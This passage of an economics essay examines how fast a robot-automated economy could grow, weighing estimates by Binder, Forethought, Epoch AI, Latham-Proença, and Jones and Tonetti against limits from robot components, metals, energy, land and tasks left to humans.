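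At first, nearly all the robot economy's new capital comes from the ordinary economy's steady investment of 10 units a year. Later, the robot economy builds most of its capital itself, and its growth approaches the maximum rate. If the ordinary economy invested 1 unit a year instead of 10, the first doubling would take just under eight years, only about twice as long.

For AI Frontiers, Binder reports a fuller calculation with 71 industries, in which an imaginary planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. Electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. Machine-building can grow quickly from the start because it is small and can draw on the rest of the economy. Electricity takes longer to double at first because it is already a large industry, needs a lot of capital, and has few idle hours to use up. By the second doubling, the economy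 has many more factories making capital goods, so it can build power stations faster.

The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. At first, investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive. Factories might even hire more people during the boom, so the robot economy could begin with ordinary input mobilization.

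### Two shorter routes to a one-year doubling

Forethought reached a similar doubling time in two simpler ways. The first compares factories' output with the value of their capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think human labour costs and the time needed to build factories make the two-year estimate too optimistic. But they expect longer operating hours and better management by AI to outweigh both, bringing the doubling time to a year or less.

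The ratio implies a doubling time of 1.4 years, rather than two, if new factories start producing at once, or 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital also wears out each year. A more serious weakness is that the calculation leaves out the capital in the mines, roads and power stations that manufacturers depend on. Binder's method includes it.

The second approach estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But this price assumes that existing factories make the robot. Including the cost of rapidly building new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from robot production lowers it to about one year.

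Forethought rightly gives this second estimate less weight. The estimate values robot work at present wages, which would fall as robots became common. A robot can also pay for itself long before the economy has doubled. In Binder's calculation, a $30,000 robot does so in about six weeks, but the economy takes more than a year to double because robots need factories, tools and power.

The two approaches support the rough size of Binder's result, but they do not confirm it independently, because all three estimates assume that robots can do the work and two use similar American data on factories and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect the first real doublings to take a few years.

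### How many robots are there to start with?

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms for factories in 2025, but that production was doubling only every eight years.

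Precision gearboxes are likely to be the first component to run short. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a gearbox, called a reducer, to lower the speed and increase the force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, along with other types. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, production could not exceed about 500,000 robots a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

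This limit can rise, since makers of reducers don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, and Chinese firms are already expanding. But building a robot factory takes six to nine months in China when money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

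Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think:

- production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable;
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers of reducers expand aggressively;
- more than 15 million would take unusually good luck.

Past surges in demand suggest a higher range of 10 to 30 million. American fighter plane production, for example, grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and then nearly tripled each year. But that comparison does not show where the reducers would come from.

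Ten million humanoids a year would be a remarkable increase in production but would add little to the world's labour. If each did the work of four people, one year's production would equal 40 million workers, or about 1 per cent of the world's workforce. To reach that level, production would have to double about every six and a half months between 2025 and 2030, much faster than Binder's economy as a whole. A small industry can grow this fast because it can take steel, motors and factory space from larger ones, but it cannot keep up that pace once robots make up a substantial part of the economy.

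Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build other robots, and they assume that people run the factories. Both choices make their estimate conservative for the later years, but matter less at the start, when few capable robots exist.

### What robots could do in 2026

By 2026, humanoid robots were working unaided in factories, mostly on narrow, repetitive tasks. In January, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech said that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human, and only in jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality (Ngo, 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). The company is aiming for 80 per cent, MERICS reports, and the robot can change its own battery, which lets it work almost continuously.

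Siemens used another humanoid to carry containers to its logistics workers. It moved 60 containers an hour and ran for more than eight hours. It picked up and placed containers successfully over 90 per cent of the time, so up to six in 60 attempts could fail.

At a bearing factory in South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Digit moves 25-pound baskets from a press to a washing machine. IIoT World reports that it works eight hours a day inside a plastic cage required by safety rules. The robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for a new employee. The worker who used to carry the baskets now does inspections.

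These robots fall far short of the ones in Binder's central estimate, where a $30,000 robot replaces four workers, at $7,500 per worker. If a robot at that price worked a single shift at 30 to 50 per cent of human productivity, it would cost $60,000 to $100,000 per worker replaced, or 8 to 13 times as much. That would be close to his pessimistic case, in which the economy still doubles in about two years. The price of present robots is therefore a smaller obstacle than the range of tasks they can do, because his calculation requires robots to do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing.

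Humanoids may not be the right machines for most of those jobs. In the best demonstrations, humanoids sort about 1,000 parcels an hour, while specialised machines sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, according to The Robot Report. Writing in AI Frontiers, Binder expects an automated economy to rely on machines of many shapes, including robotic arms and self-driving excavators and cranes. Counting only humanoids therefore understates how much equipment better AI could use, though much of it would need new controls or tools.

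### Where the estimates could be wrong

Binder assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, which probably biases his growth estimate downward. Firms adopted those methods when labour was expensive, so they bought machines to save labour. They also pay for offices and drivers' cabs that robots wouldn't need. If labour became cheap, firms could use more of it and less capital. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says older American tables give faster growth. He expects the same of China, because production there uses more labour, but he found no reliable Chinese data.

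Technology would also change as production expanded. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before they become cheap enough for their growth rate to double. Suppose this takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on, so that output would become infinite within six years. Some limit would stop the acceleration before then. Still, an estimate that assumes fixed methods could quickly go out of date, though experience with solar panels or chemicals is a weak guide to an entire economy.

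The data are in dollars at 2017 prices, so a dollar's worth of steel stands for a fixed quantity of steel, and later price changes do not affect the calculation. The bigger problem is that each industry makes many products. The tables count a dollar of machinery the same way whether it buys a simple pump or a precision machine tool, so an industry average can suggest adequate supply even when one essential part is scarce. For example, reducers are a tiny share of national spending, but a shortage of them could hold up robot production for years.

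The capital figures also cover only about 70 groups rather than all 398 industries, so Binder gives each industry its group's average capital per dollar of output. He also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything itself with American methods, though it now imports many parts and machines. The results for other countries make a large error from this assumption less likely, but the tables behind them are even coarser.

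Computer chips are the most disputed example of a bottleneck that averages could hide. Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that such a complicated industry, with its long waits for equipment, could double every year. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip production over the next decade, although they think a large expansion is plausible. AI that could replace those specialists would ease the shortage, but the equipment would still take time to build.

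Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long waits by starting more production earlier. He concedes that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry and that he has not studied it in detail. He also accepts that computing could slow growth considerably if AI needed a thousand times as much of it as he assumes, though he expects costs to fall. His answer is more convincing for an economy that has already adjusted than for the first few years, when many industries would want the same scarce chips.

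The transition would be less smooth in practice than under the imaginary planner, who knows which industries to expand, never builds a factory in the wrong place and has no trouble with permits or owners who refuse to sell. Real investors would have to guess how fast robots would improve and whether a factory would still have customers when it opened. They might also hesitate to build machines that cheaper ones would soon replace. Four years is therefore closer to the shortest time in which electricity output could double with 2017 methods than to a forecast.

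## What would run short if the whole world expanded at once?

A small economy that grows fast can buy what it lacks from everyone else. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan depended on the outside world for four things:

- Techniques. The White House (1997) pointed out during the Asian financial crisis that catching-up economies can take over both the technology and the management methods of richer ones.
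- Machinery. Firms could import looms and machine tools long before anyone at home could make them.
- Materials. The four had little oil or ore of their own, and bought both at world prices that their purchases hardly affected.
- Markets. Their factories sold far more clothing and electronics abroad than their own people could have bought.

The rest of the world could supply all this easily because the four economies were tiny. Groningen's *KILM-GGDC Data set for Developing countries* puts their combined output in 1966 at $94 billion, in 1990 prices. World output was then about $11 trillion on Angus Maddison's estimates, so the four produced a little under 1 per cent of it. When they grew by 10 per cent in a year, they added less than 0.1 per cent to world demand. By 2000 their output had risen almost fourteenfold but was still only about 3.5 per cent of the world's.

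### How trade props up the return on capital

Trade also helps a small economy in a less obvious way. *Growth and Interdependence* (Ventura, 1997) explains East Asia's growth by combining a standard growth model with the old result from trade theory that free trade in goods can equalise wages and returns on capital between countries, even if neither workers nor capital can cross borders.

Suppose the world has two industries. Garment factories use $10,000 of capital per worker and steelworks use $50,000. At world prices, both can pay a wage of $5,000 and a return on capital of 20 per cent. A country with 100 workers and $20,000 of capital per worker employs 75 people in garments and 25 in steel. If it doubles its capital, it can employ 25 in garments and 75 in steel. Neither industry uses more capital per worker than before, so the return stays at 20 per cent, but the country's output per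 worker rises from $9,000 to $13,000. The country exports the extra steel and imports the garments it no longer makes.

A closed economy could not do this, because its people would still need the garments. It would have to give each worker more equipment within each industry, and the return on capital would fall. The trading economy has the same problem once capital reaches $50,000 per worker, because nobody is left in garments to move. From then on, returns diminish as in Solow's model.

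The world is a closed economy. If every country moves into steel, steel gets cheaper and the return on capital falls everywhere. Ventura (2005) restates the model in *A Global View of Economic Growth* and describes its diminishing returns as "global and not local".

If an economy with 1 per cent of the world's workers and capital is the only one to quadruple its capital, its income rises to 2.2 times its original level and the return on capital falls by less than 2 per cent, assuming capital has its usual weight of 0.4. If every country quadruples its capital, each one's income rises to only 1.7 times its original level, and the return falls by 56 per cent.

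East Asia fits the model only in part. South Korea's return on capital fell by about 4 per cent a year in both Young's and Hsieh's figures, but under the model it should not fall while a country is still moving between industries at fixed world prices. Hong Kong's return held up much better, but Hong Kong also accumulated capital more slowly. Ventura accepts that wages differ too much around the world for the simple version of the model to be true. Bajona and Kehoe (2006) add that equal wages and returns across countries in one period need not last into the next, and that trading countries can diverge. Trade probably slowed the fall in East Asian returns without preventing it, and it would not do even that if the whole world expanded at once.

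### How much human surplus labour is left?

Many of the world's people are still in low-productivity work. About 900 million people farm, roughly a quarter of all workers, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization. The International Labour Organization counts about 2 billion informal workers, nearly three fifths of all workers, whose jobs give them no legal or social protection. Most farmers are in this group.

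How long this reserve would last depends on which jobs count as modern. Suppose modern employment grows by 5 per cent a year, about as fast as employment outside farming grew in South Korea and Taiwan, while the world's workforce grows by 1 per cent.

| Jobs counted as modern | Share of workers now | Years until the share reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs outside farming | 75% | 6 |
| Formal jobs only | 42% | 21 |

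The lower figure leaves out street traders and casual labourers, whom Lewis would have counted as surplus. The higher one treats every informal worker as available, although many earn too much to leave for an ordinary factory wage. In either case, wages would start to rise well before the reserve ran out, as they did in China when half its workers were still on farms. Much of the reserve is in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, so employers elsewhere could hire from it only by bringing in immigrants or investing there.

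These farm workers are numerous, but moving them to other work would add little to world output, because farming accounts for only about 4 per cent of it. If four fifths of farmers left and each produced twice as much elsewhere, world output would get a one-time rise of about 3 per cent. If each produced four times as much, the rise would be about 10 per cent. Most of the growth in a boom like East Asia's would have to come from equipping and educating these workers, as it did there.

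A boom on this scale would also put pressure on world markets in a way the four economies never did. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, puts the population of low- and middle-income countries outside China at 5.4 billion and their average output at $4,200 a head. Together these countries produce $23 trillion a year, about a fifth of the world total of $110 trillion given in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). If they grew by 8 per cent a year for twenty years, their annual output would reach $106 trillion, nearly as much as the whole world produces now.

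### Metals, oil and electricity

Robots could replace the missing workers, but the economy would need more metal and energy as it grew. Miners need more equipment for each tonne as they turn to poorer deposits. To test how much this matters, Binder multiplies the capital that mines and wells require in *The AI Industrial Explosion* and recalculates the self-reproduction rate. Before this change, the rate is 0.79 a year, with factories running day and night and the cost of robots and computing included.

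| Capital needed per unit of output | All mining, oil and gas | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Metals hardly slow growth, because mining them takes only a small part of the economy's capital. Copper is the most troublesome of the metals that industry uses in bulk. Its ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment means mining about that much again. Binder estimates that ore would then contain 0.37 per cent copper and that mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. After a tenfold expansion, ore would contain about 0.15 per cent copper and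 mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Near 0.1 per cent, the copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out, and extracting it could take a hundred times as much energy or more.

Long before that, manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable that carries the same current has about 1.6 times the cross-section but half the weight. Some rarer metals have poorer substitutes. Dysprosium, for example, is used in strong magnets that must work at high temperatures, and the common alternative magnets have about a tenth of the magnetic energy. Binder estimates that a tenfold expansion would raise the capital needed per tonne of dysprosium to seven times the present level. His averages would not show whether a shortage of such a metal was holding up the robot industry.

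Oil is a bigger problem because people burn most of it. Producers could still recover about 1,500 billion barrels, roughly as many as they have already extracted. Binder estimates that building the capital now in use took 500 billion barrels. At that rate, the remaining oil could build three more economies of the present size, which agrees with his statement that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust it. But an appendix also includes the oil that vehicles, heating and chemical plants would use during the expansion, which brings the total for a single doubling to 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. On the appendix's figures, the oil would run out when the economy was between two and a half and three times its present size. Cheap oil would run out sooner, and by the end of the first doubling each new barrel would take about twice as much capital to produce.

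Natural gas could last until the economy had grown about eight- to tenfold. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculates how fast the economy could grow if it ran entirely on electricity from other sources. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so electricity use would rise by only 42 per cent. But solar panels, batteries and reactors need more capital than the plants they replace. At the costs expected for 2030, the economy could grow at 0.45 a year on solar power with four hours of battery storage, and at 0.50 on nuclear power. It would double in about a year and a half, compared with under eleven months on fossil fuels at today's costs. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital, growth on fossil fuels would fall to 0.58 a year, and most of their advantage would disappear.

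Binder's summary figures don't fully reflect this slowdown. In them, he allows for depletion and the switch to clean power by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuels, which gives 0.70 a year. His own estimates for solar and nuclear power are well below that. Combined with his assumptions about construction delays and saving, they imply growth of roughly 0.20 to 0.23 a year, so the economy would double every three to three and a half years rather than every two.

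These figures are rough because they assume a grid with a single source of power and no extra transmission lines. They also assume no new technology, though solar power keeps getting cheaper. Solar power and batteries would allow growth of 0.37 a year at 2023 costs and 0.49 at the costs expected for 2035. Binder argued on Forethought's podcast that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. His calculations support that for the first few doublings, though the switch away from fossil fuels could cut the maximum growth rate by about two fifths.

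### What rising rents would do to growth

Metals and power become more expensive as an economy grows, but with enough capital it can get more of them. Nobody can create much more land, however, so Ricardo's fear of rising rents, which Lewis took seriously, becomes important.

A small change to the production function shows how this would affect a robot economy. Let W be everything the economy can build, including robots, and let X be land and other resources in fixed supply:

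Y = A W^(1−β) X^β

The exponent β is the share of income that goes to the owners of X. Since X does not grow,

gY = gA + (1−β) gW

Each doubling of W now raises output by less than double, so output per unit of wealth falls, and with it the amount available to reinvest. The earlier robot economy, with robots at $50,000 and 30 per cent of output invested, grew by 11.1 per cent a year without any improvement in technique. With a fixed factor, it slows down as it gets richer:

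| Share of income going to the fixed factor (β) | Output growth at the start, % | When wealth is 10 times as large | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 1.1 | none |

Land and minerals probably earn about 5 to 10 per cent of income in rich countries today. At those shares, growth stays fast by ordinary standards until the economy is many times its present size. At a share of 20 per cent, growth stops when wealth has increased about 350-fold, because all investment then goes into replacing what wears out.

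The table may overstate saving. It is calculated as if landowners invest the same share of their income as everyone else, whereas Lewis thought that landowners spent most of theirs. In the earlier Lewis example, 40 points of output went to profits. If 10 of those points went to rents instead, and landowners spent them, the capitalist sector's growth would fall from 13.3 to 10 per cent a year.

A more important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 1, which keeps rent's share of income constant. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, and rent started at 5 per cent of income, a tenfold increase in wealth would raise output to 6.9 times its original level and rent to 34 per cent of income. After a hundredfold increase, output would be less than 17 times its original level and rent would be 84 per cent of income. Output could never exceed twenty times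 its original level, however much wealth grew, so land would limit growth as Ricardo feared, even with no shortage of workers.

We don't know which case is closer to the truth. Aluminium can replace copper and tall buildings can economise on land, but nobody has observed substitution over a hundredfold expansion. Better techniques can also make up for a fixed factor. With an elasticity of 1 and steady TFP growth, the economy's long-run growth rate is

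g = gA / β

TFP growth of 0.8 per cent a year, the American rate in 2025, can sustain growth of 8 per cent if β is 0.10 and 4 per cent if β is 0.20. In an economy without robots, the same TFP growth supports only a little over 1 per cent growth in output per worker, because human labour is also in limited supply and has a much larger share of income than land.

### When there is nobody left to copy

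The world as a whole cannot borrow techniques from richer economies the way South Korea and Taiwan did. Although poorer countries still have plenty to copy, the leading economies do not.

This matters less while an economy can build its own labour. Such an economy can grow fast just by making more of the same robots and tools, as the robot economy shows. A world with capable robots could therefore expand several times over before it needed new ideas. It would need them later, to find substitutes for scarce metals or to get more out of the same land.

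Automated research might supply some of these ideas. Coefficient Giving cites recent work by economists in which growth accelerates without limit once machines can both build their successors and do the research to improve them. AI is improving quickly at the kind of work research requires. Latham-Proença reports that the length of software tasks the best AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled every four to seven months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

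Faster research would not immediately relieve a shortage of copper or power, because somebody would still have to test the new battery, build the factory and open the mine. Latham-Proença treats Clark's figure as an informed personal forecast, and allows roughly another decade for construction, power supply, regulation and the reorganisation of firms. But the calculation above suggests that TFP growth at today's American rate would be enough for fast growth, if land and minerals really take only a tenth of income and the economy can substitute for them easily enough.

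### How poorer countries might follow

This section has so far assumed that the world expands as a single economy. In practice, some countries would start earlier than others. Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, models what happens if the leading countries, among which he includes China, automate first.

In the model, an economy consists of many tasks, and firms give a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. Costs fall steadily, so the machines' share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Poorer countries follow the same curve later, because wages are lower there and machines are more expensive to buy and run. The delay is

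D = h × log₂(ratio)

where h is the time it takes machine costs to halve, and the ratio is how many times less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. If machine costs halve every three years and the ratio is 10, the delay is about ten years.

Coefficient Giving illustrates this with a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but a worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, costs $2,000. The robot would have to become 25 times cheaper to compete there, which would take fourteen years at the same pace. For many jobs, the delay would be shorter than this comparison suggests. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle but also process fewer accounts, so the gap in cost per account is smaller.

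History suggests a similar delay. Latham-Proença uses estimates by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri to calculate that the slowest adopters got the internet about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. Poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively once they have them. Across 25 technologies, average use in non-Western countries was 47 per cent of the Western level. Latham-Proença adds a few years for this and arrives at a delay of ten years.

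In his central scenario, automation raises growth in the leading economies from 2 to 18 per cent a year over fifteen years. Poorer countries get the same boost ten years later, on top of ordinary growth of 2.5 per cent. By year 25, their income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay:

e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

The gap opens because the leaders spend ten more years at the higher growth rate, which is 16 percentage points above the old one. After that, both groups grow equally fast and the gap stays the same.

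On these assumptions, income per person in poorer countries still rises about fivefold in 25 years, from $4,200 to around $22,000. That is nearly 7 per cent a year, as fast as the four East Asian economies grew at their fastest. Most of the increase comes in the second half of the period. With no delay, income per person would reach about $108,000.

The result depends heavily on how much work machines eventually do. If they take over only half the tasks that people do now, growth in the leading economies peaks at 7.7 per cent, and a ten-year delay leaves poorer countries' incomes 1.8 times lower instead of five times lower. Latham-Proença took the 18 per cent from a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which owners invest 56 per cent of output, rather than estimating it from data on factories. He names land, energy and materials among the things that could make it much lower.

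He may be too optimistic in assuming that every country eventually completes the same curve. In 1800 Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, points out that many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers. Those that caught up mostly did so by exporting goods made with cheap labour and investing the earnings. Robots could close that route by making the same goods more cheaply in rich countries. Coefficient Giving accepts that countries probably won't all follow identical curves, and sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry should become more competitive.

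In Ventura's model, countries that accumulate capital make steel cheaper relative to garments, which raises wages in countries that still make garments. This benefit would disappear if the countries accumulating capital could also build robots to sew, because garments would get cheaper too. Poorer countries may also find it harder to attract the investment they need, because capital would earn more in the countries that automate first.

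The model leaves out trade and capital flows. According to Coefficient Giving, the most likely gain from trade is in raw materials, especially those used to build or power the machines. If land and minerals run short, a country with large copper deposits could earn a great deal while its wages stayed low. The share of that money spent on schools, power stations and robots at home would depend on who owned the mines and how the government taxed them.

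## Would the tasks left to humans slow growth again?

If machines can do most tasks but not all, each new robot needs a little human work to go with it. An economy full of robots could then run short of people, because the human population cannot double every year or two. The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his latest article, repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals turned brittle in the cold and leaked.

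Suppose people must go on doing 5 per cent of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1/(0.95/M + 0.05/H)

M is the amount of work done on tasks machines can do, and H is the amount done on tasks only people can do. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If H stays at 1, human work limits output just as scarce land did in the earlier example with the same elasticity. However large M becomes, output cannot rise above 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

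The ceiling falls to 3.6 times the starting output at an elasticity of 0.3, and to 2.1 times at 0.2. At 0.75 it is 8,000 times, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

But H would probably not stay at 1. If people did every task at the start, only one worker in twenty was doing the 5 per cent that machines can't do. If the other nineteen lose their jobs to machines and move into those tasks, H rises to 20 and the ceiling rises to 20/0.05, or 400 times the starting output.

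### What automation has done so far

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to put real numbers into a model of this kind, in which people or machines can do each task and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but those also reflect firms giving more tasks to machines when wages are high, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Data on computers offer some support for a low figure. Computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously.

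No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated, decade by decade. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell by about 1.7 per cent a year.

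As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises output per worker. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points a year. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew by only 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves no growth to be explained by people getting better at their remaining tasks or by other kinds of progress. TFP still grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so the improvement must have come from machines. With capital's share of income at 0.35, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

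Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 per cent of TFP growth after 1950 would have disappeared if firms had used better machines only for the tasks already automated in that year. So weak links held back growth in the past, and the economy grew by steadily removing them.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the "weak link" in their results.

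### A slow acceleration or a fast one

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. Machines then take over more tasks, output rises, and the economy can spend more on research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

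The paper has changed several times:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in 2060 compared with steady growth, if past automation continues | +19% | +13% | +15% |
| Growth in 2030, if all machines improve like computers | | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040, if all machines improve like computers | | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The May figures come from Jones's slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the newest version also lowers the elasticity to 0.2. That change fits Jones's published article, in which replacing all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19 per cent.

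A lower elasticity should slow growth, so something else in the newest version must have more than made up for it. The March paper shows how the elasticity works. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the long-run outcome depends on a ratio that is roughly

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity. People are assumed to get 0.5 per cent better at their tasks each year, and output initially grows by 3 per cent. Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1.

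Past automation gives a ratio close to 1. Jones and Tonetti's more exact figure is 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19 per cent a year, though the economy takes well over a century to approach that rate. Lowering only the elasticity, to 0.2, would reduce the ratio to about 0.88 and eventual growth to about 7 per cent a year. If automation instead proceeds at the pace seen in computers, the ratio is about 2 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

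If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. But in the scenario based on past automation, that limit makes no visible difference to growth for about 75 years. At the past pace, the human share of tasks would take almost 80 years to fall from 19 to 5 per cent. Growth over the next few decades is therefore slow in this scenario because machines take over ordinary tasks gradually, and hardly at all because of the few tasks they may never do.

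### Will machines reach the remaining tasks sooner?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. He argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can't show the effect of AI systems that apply what they learn from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

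Binder, in AI Frontiers, argues that AI able to do every office job could also do physical work. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them. The machines could make the necessary movements, but a person had to control them. In his talk, Jones pointed instead to self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

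Recent progress suggests that office work will be automated faster than the past pace of automation implies, since AI can complete increasingly long software tasks. The evidence is weaker for physical work, because humanoid robots in 2026 still do only a few repetitive jobs.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives other reasons to expect faster growth. In the model, research improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real firms would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because if H stays at 1, the human tasks come to earn most of the economy's income, as scarce land did.

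Coey also suggests adding digital workers that firms can accumulate. Capital in the model can already do a task without human help, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that are still too difficult or expensive for other machines.

### Displaced workers as a new reserve

Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty because machines cannot, the workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

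In the example, this works just as he describes. Suppose people are equally good at every task and firms move them to wherever they add most:

| Work on machine tasks (M) | Output if H stays at 1 | Output if workers move | Wage if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 290 | 210 |
| No limit | 20 | 400 | 400 |

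Until M reaches 20, human work can expand as fast as machine work. Output grows as fast as M, and the elasticity makes no difference because neither kind of work becomes scarce. Wages stay flat, as in Lewis's model, because a worker adds as much to output as before.

When M reaches 20, everyone has moved. This is a turning point in Lewis's sense, though automation created the surplus labour that has run out. Wages start to rise, and output grows more slowly than machine work. How much further output can grow depends heavily on the elasticity. It can grow another twentyfold at 0.5, but only 3.6-fold at 0.3 and about twofold at 0.2.

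A twentyfold expansion takes a little over four doublings, so in Binder's economy the reserve might last less than a decade. If machines became able to do four fifths of the remaining human tasks in that time, people would be left with 1 per cent of all tasks, and the turning point would not come until output had grown a hundredfold.

Jones and Tonetti's main model includes this reserve, because its workers also concentrate on fewer tasks. That is where the 2.4 percentage points a year came from. But one of their simpler calculations leaves the reserve out. They find that GDP would rise by just under a fifth if AI did all cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost, and the amount of other work stayed the same. If the displaced office workers doubled the labour available for manual tasks, and were as good at them as existing manual workers, GDP would rise by 48 per cent.

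Their data also suggest that the reserve is smaller than Binder's figure implies. Machines already do 81 per cent of tasks, so people do only the other 19 per cent. If 5 per cent of all tasks stayed human, moving everyone into them would raise the labour there 3.8-fold. For Binder's twentyfold increase, people would have to keep only one in twenty of the tasks they do now, or about 1 per cent of all tasks.

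The displaced workers would also need the right skills. If only a quarter of the displaced workers in the example could learn the remaining work, H would rise to 5.75 instead of 20, and the ceiling on output would be 115 instead of 400. Lewis thought employers and governments could train people to fill such gaps, but in an economy that doubled every year or two, even a three-year apprenticeship would cause a serious delay.

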